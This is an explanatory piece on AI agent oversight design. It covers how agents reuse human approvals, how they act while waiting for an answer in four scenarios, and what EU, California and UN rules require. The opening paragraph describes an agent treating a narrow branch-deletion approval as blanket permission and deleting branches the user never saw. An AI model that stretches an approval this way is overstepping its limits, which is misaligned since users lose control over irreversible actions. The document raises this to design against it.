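An agent can also reuse earlier answers, but it may remember an answer as broader than it was. A user who approved the deletion of six branches had seen their names, owners and dates. If the agent records this as "the user allows old branches to be deleted", it will later delete branches the user has never seen. Auto mode's guard sometimes made the same mistake.

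A safer record includes the facts behind the approval, the person who gave it and the date it expires. The agent reuses the approval only if the new case matches on all three, and otherwise asks again. If the same question keeps coming up, the rule's owner can decide whether to change the rule.

A run of approvals is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a reviewer has approved 20 similar deletions without rejecting any, they might still reject up to about 14% of such deletions, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 approvals in a row. Both figures assume that the reviewer looked carefully each time and that the next deletion resembles the earlier ones.

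### Four cases with different time limits

The right design depends on how quickly the situation gets worse. The time limits and losses in the cases below are assumptions, so an operator would need to replace them with its own.

| Case | Time for an answer | During the wait | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car at a junction | Seconds | Stays put if it blocks nobody | Follows the default for that situation |
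| Suspected network intrusion | Minutes | Disconnects the machine | Keeps it disconnected |
| Medication order | Minutes to hours | Prepares the order and gathers test results | Follows a default that a doctor set for that drug |
| Overnight coding task | Until morning | Works on everything else | Leaves the doubtful step undone |

Suppose a car at a junction can safely wait ten seconds for a remote assistant, and assistants answer in five seconds on average. The car gets an answer in time 86% of the time. If a blackout slows the average answer to a minute, that falls to 15%, and the cars must rely on a default they rarely used before for most of their decisions. A company should therefore test its defaults as if no assistant will ever answer.

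Waymo's cars can act without an answer from a remote assistant. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that assistants give guidance but the car always keeps control of the driving. The car still needs different defaults for different situations. At a dark traffic signal it can take its turn, but at a school bus with its stop arms out it should stay where it is. If an ambulance is behind it, staying put is the wrong choice. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026).

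Suppose an agent that monitors a company's network thinks there is a 30% chance that an attacker controls one of the servers. Leaving an attacker connected loses 8 points a minute, while disconnecting a healthy server loses 1 point a minute. If the security team takes 20 minutes to answer, the expected loss is 0.3 × 8 × 20 = 48 points from leaving the server connected and 0.7 × 1 × 20 = 14 points from disconnecting it. The agent should disconnect the server first and then ask the team.

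The response time multiplies both losses, so it doesn't affect which is smaller. With these numbers, the agent should disconnect the server whenever the chance of an intrusion is above one in nine. This rule works because the team can reconnect a server in a moment. The agent should still ask before wiping the server, which would destroy evidence as well as data. It also needs a different default for a server that controls something physical, such as hospital equipment. An attacker could fake signs of an intrusion to make the agent disconnect healthy servers, so the operator should limit how many it can disconnect without a person's approval.

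An undo period doesn't help with a medication order, because nobody can take back a dose. But waiting can also harm the patient. While the agent waits for a doctor, it can prepare the order, find the latest test results and list alternative drugs, so that the doctor can decide quickly.

If doctors answer in ten minutes on average and the patient can safely wait for 30, 95% of questions get an answer in time. For the other 50 of every 1,000 orders the agent asks about, it must follow a default, so the default needs as much medical thought as the rule. For a new drug that may interact with one the patient already takes, the safer default is usually to hold the order and alert the doctor on call. For a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, missing a dose could be worse than continuing. "Refuse when unsure" doesn't suit both cases, so doctors should set the defaults for each group of drugs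 in advance.

Suppose a user gives an agent 12 separate coding jobs, leaves at 6 pm and returns at 8 am. One of the jobs runs into an unclear rule, and the user won't answer questions overnight, however quickly they reply during the day. If the agent sets that job aside and continues, it will finish the other 11 by morning, compared with five or six on average if it stops there.

Better still, the agent can look through all 12 jobs before the user leaves and ask any obvious questions then. It should hold the remaining question overnight, report it clearly in the morning, and check that nothing has changed before acting on the answer. The operator also needs to know how its software behaves unattended. Repeated denials in auto mode, for example, could end the session overnight.

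### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight in Article 14, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that tidies up branches would not normally be one of them, but an agent that is part of a medical device might be. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

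- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action or set a time limit for an answer, so it allows undo periods and deadline defaults as long as people can still intervene. One exception is remote identification of people from features such as their faces, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article also doesn't define a safe state, so developers have to work out what that means for their own systems. For a robot carrying hot oil, a button that cuts the power may not be enough.

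These duties do not apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028.

California's rules deal with late answers more directly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced on 28 April 2026 that it had adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company that uses remote assistants must explain to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. Assistants may only answer the kinds of request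 they have trained for, and must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The rules on assistants apply to vehicles in commercial service as well as those in testing (California DMV, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*).

To test cars with nobody in the driver's seat, a company must also describe what the cars can do if the communication link fails or gets worse, and how staff will deal with a car that has stopped in a minimal risk condition. For lighter vehicles, it must staff an emergency telephone line and answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The section on remote assistants sets no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer, so a company could meet its staffing duties and still have cars waiting during a blackout.

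The UN's forum on vehicle standards approved international rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but they were not yet in force in October 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The rules take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

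It will say little about remote help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal for the next version. According to the proposal, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal would distinguish between watching a vehicle, advising it and intervening. GlobalAutoRegs also lists remote assistance among the subjects the first version left out. Until a later version covers it, national rules and the companies themselves will determine how long a car should wait for advice.
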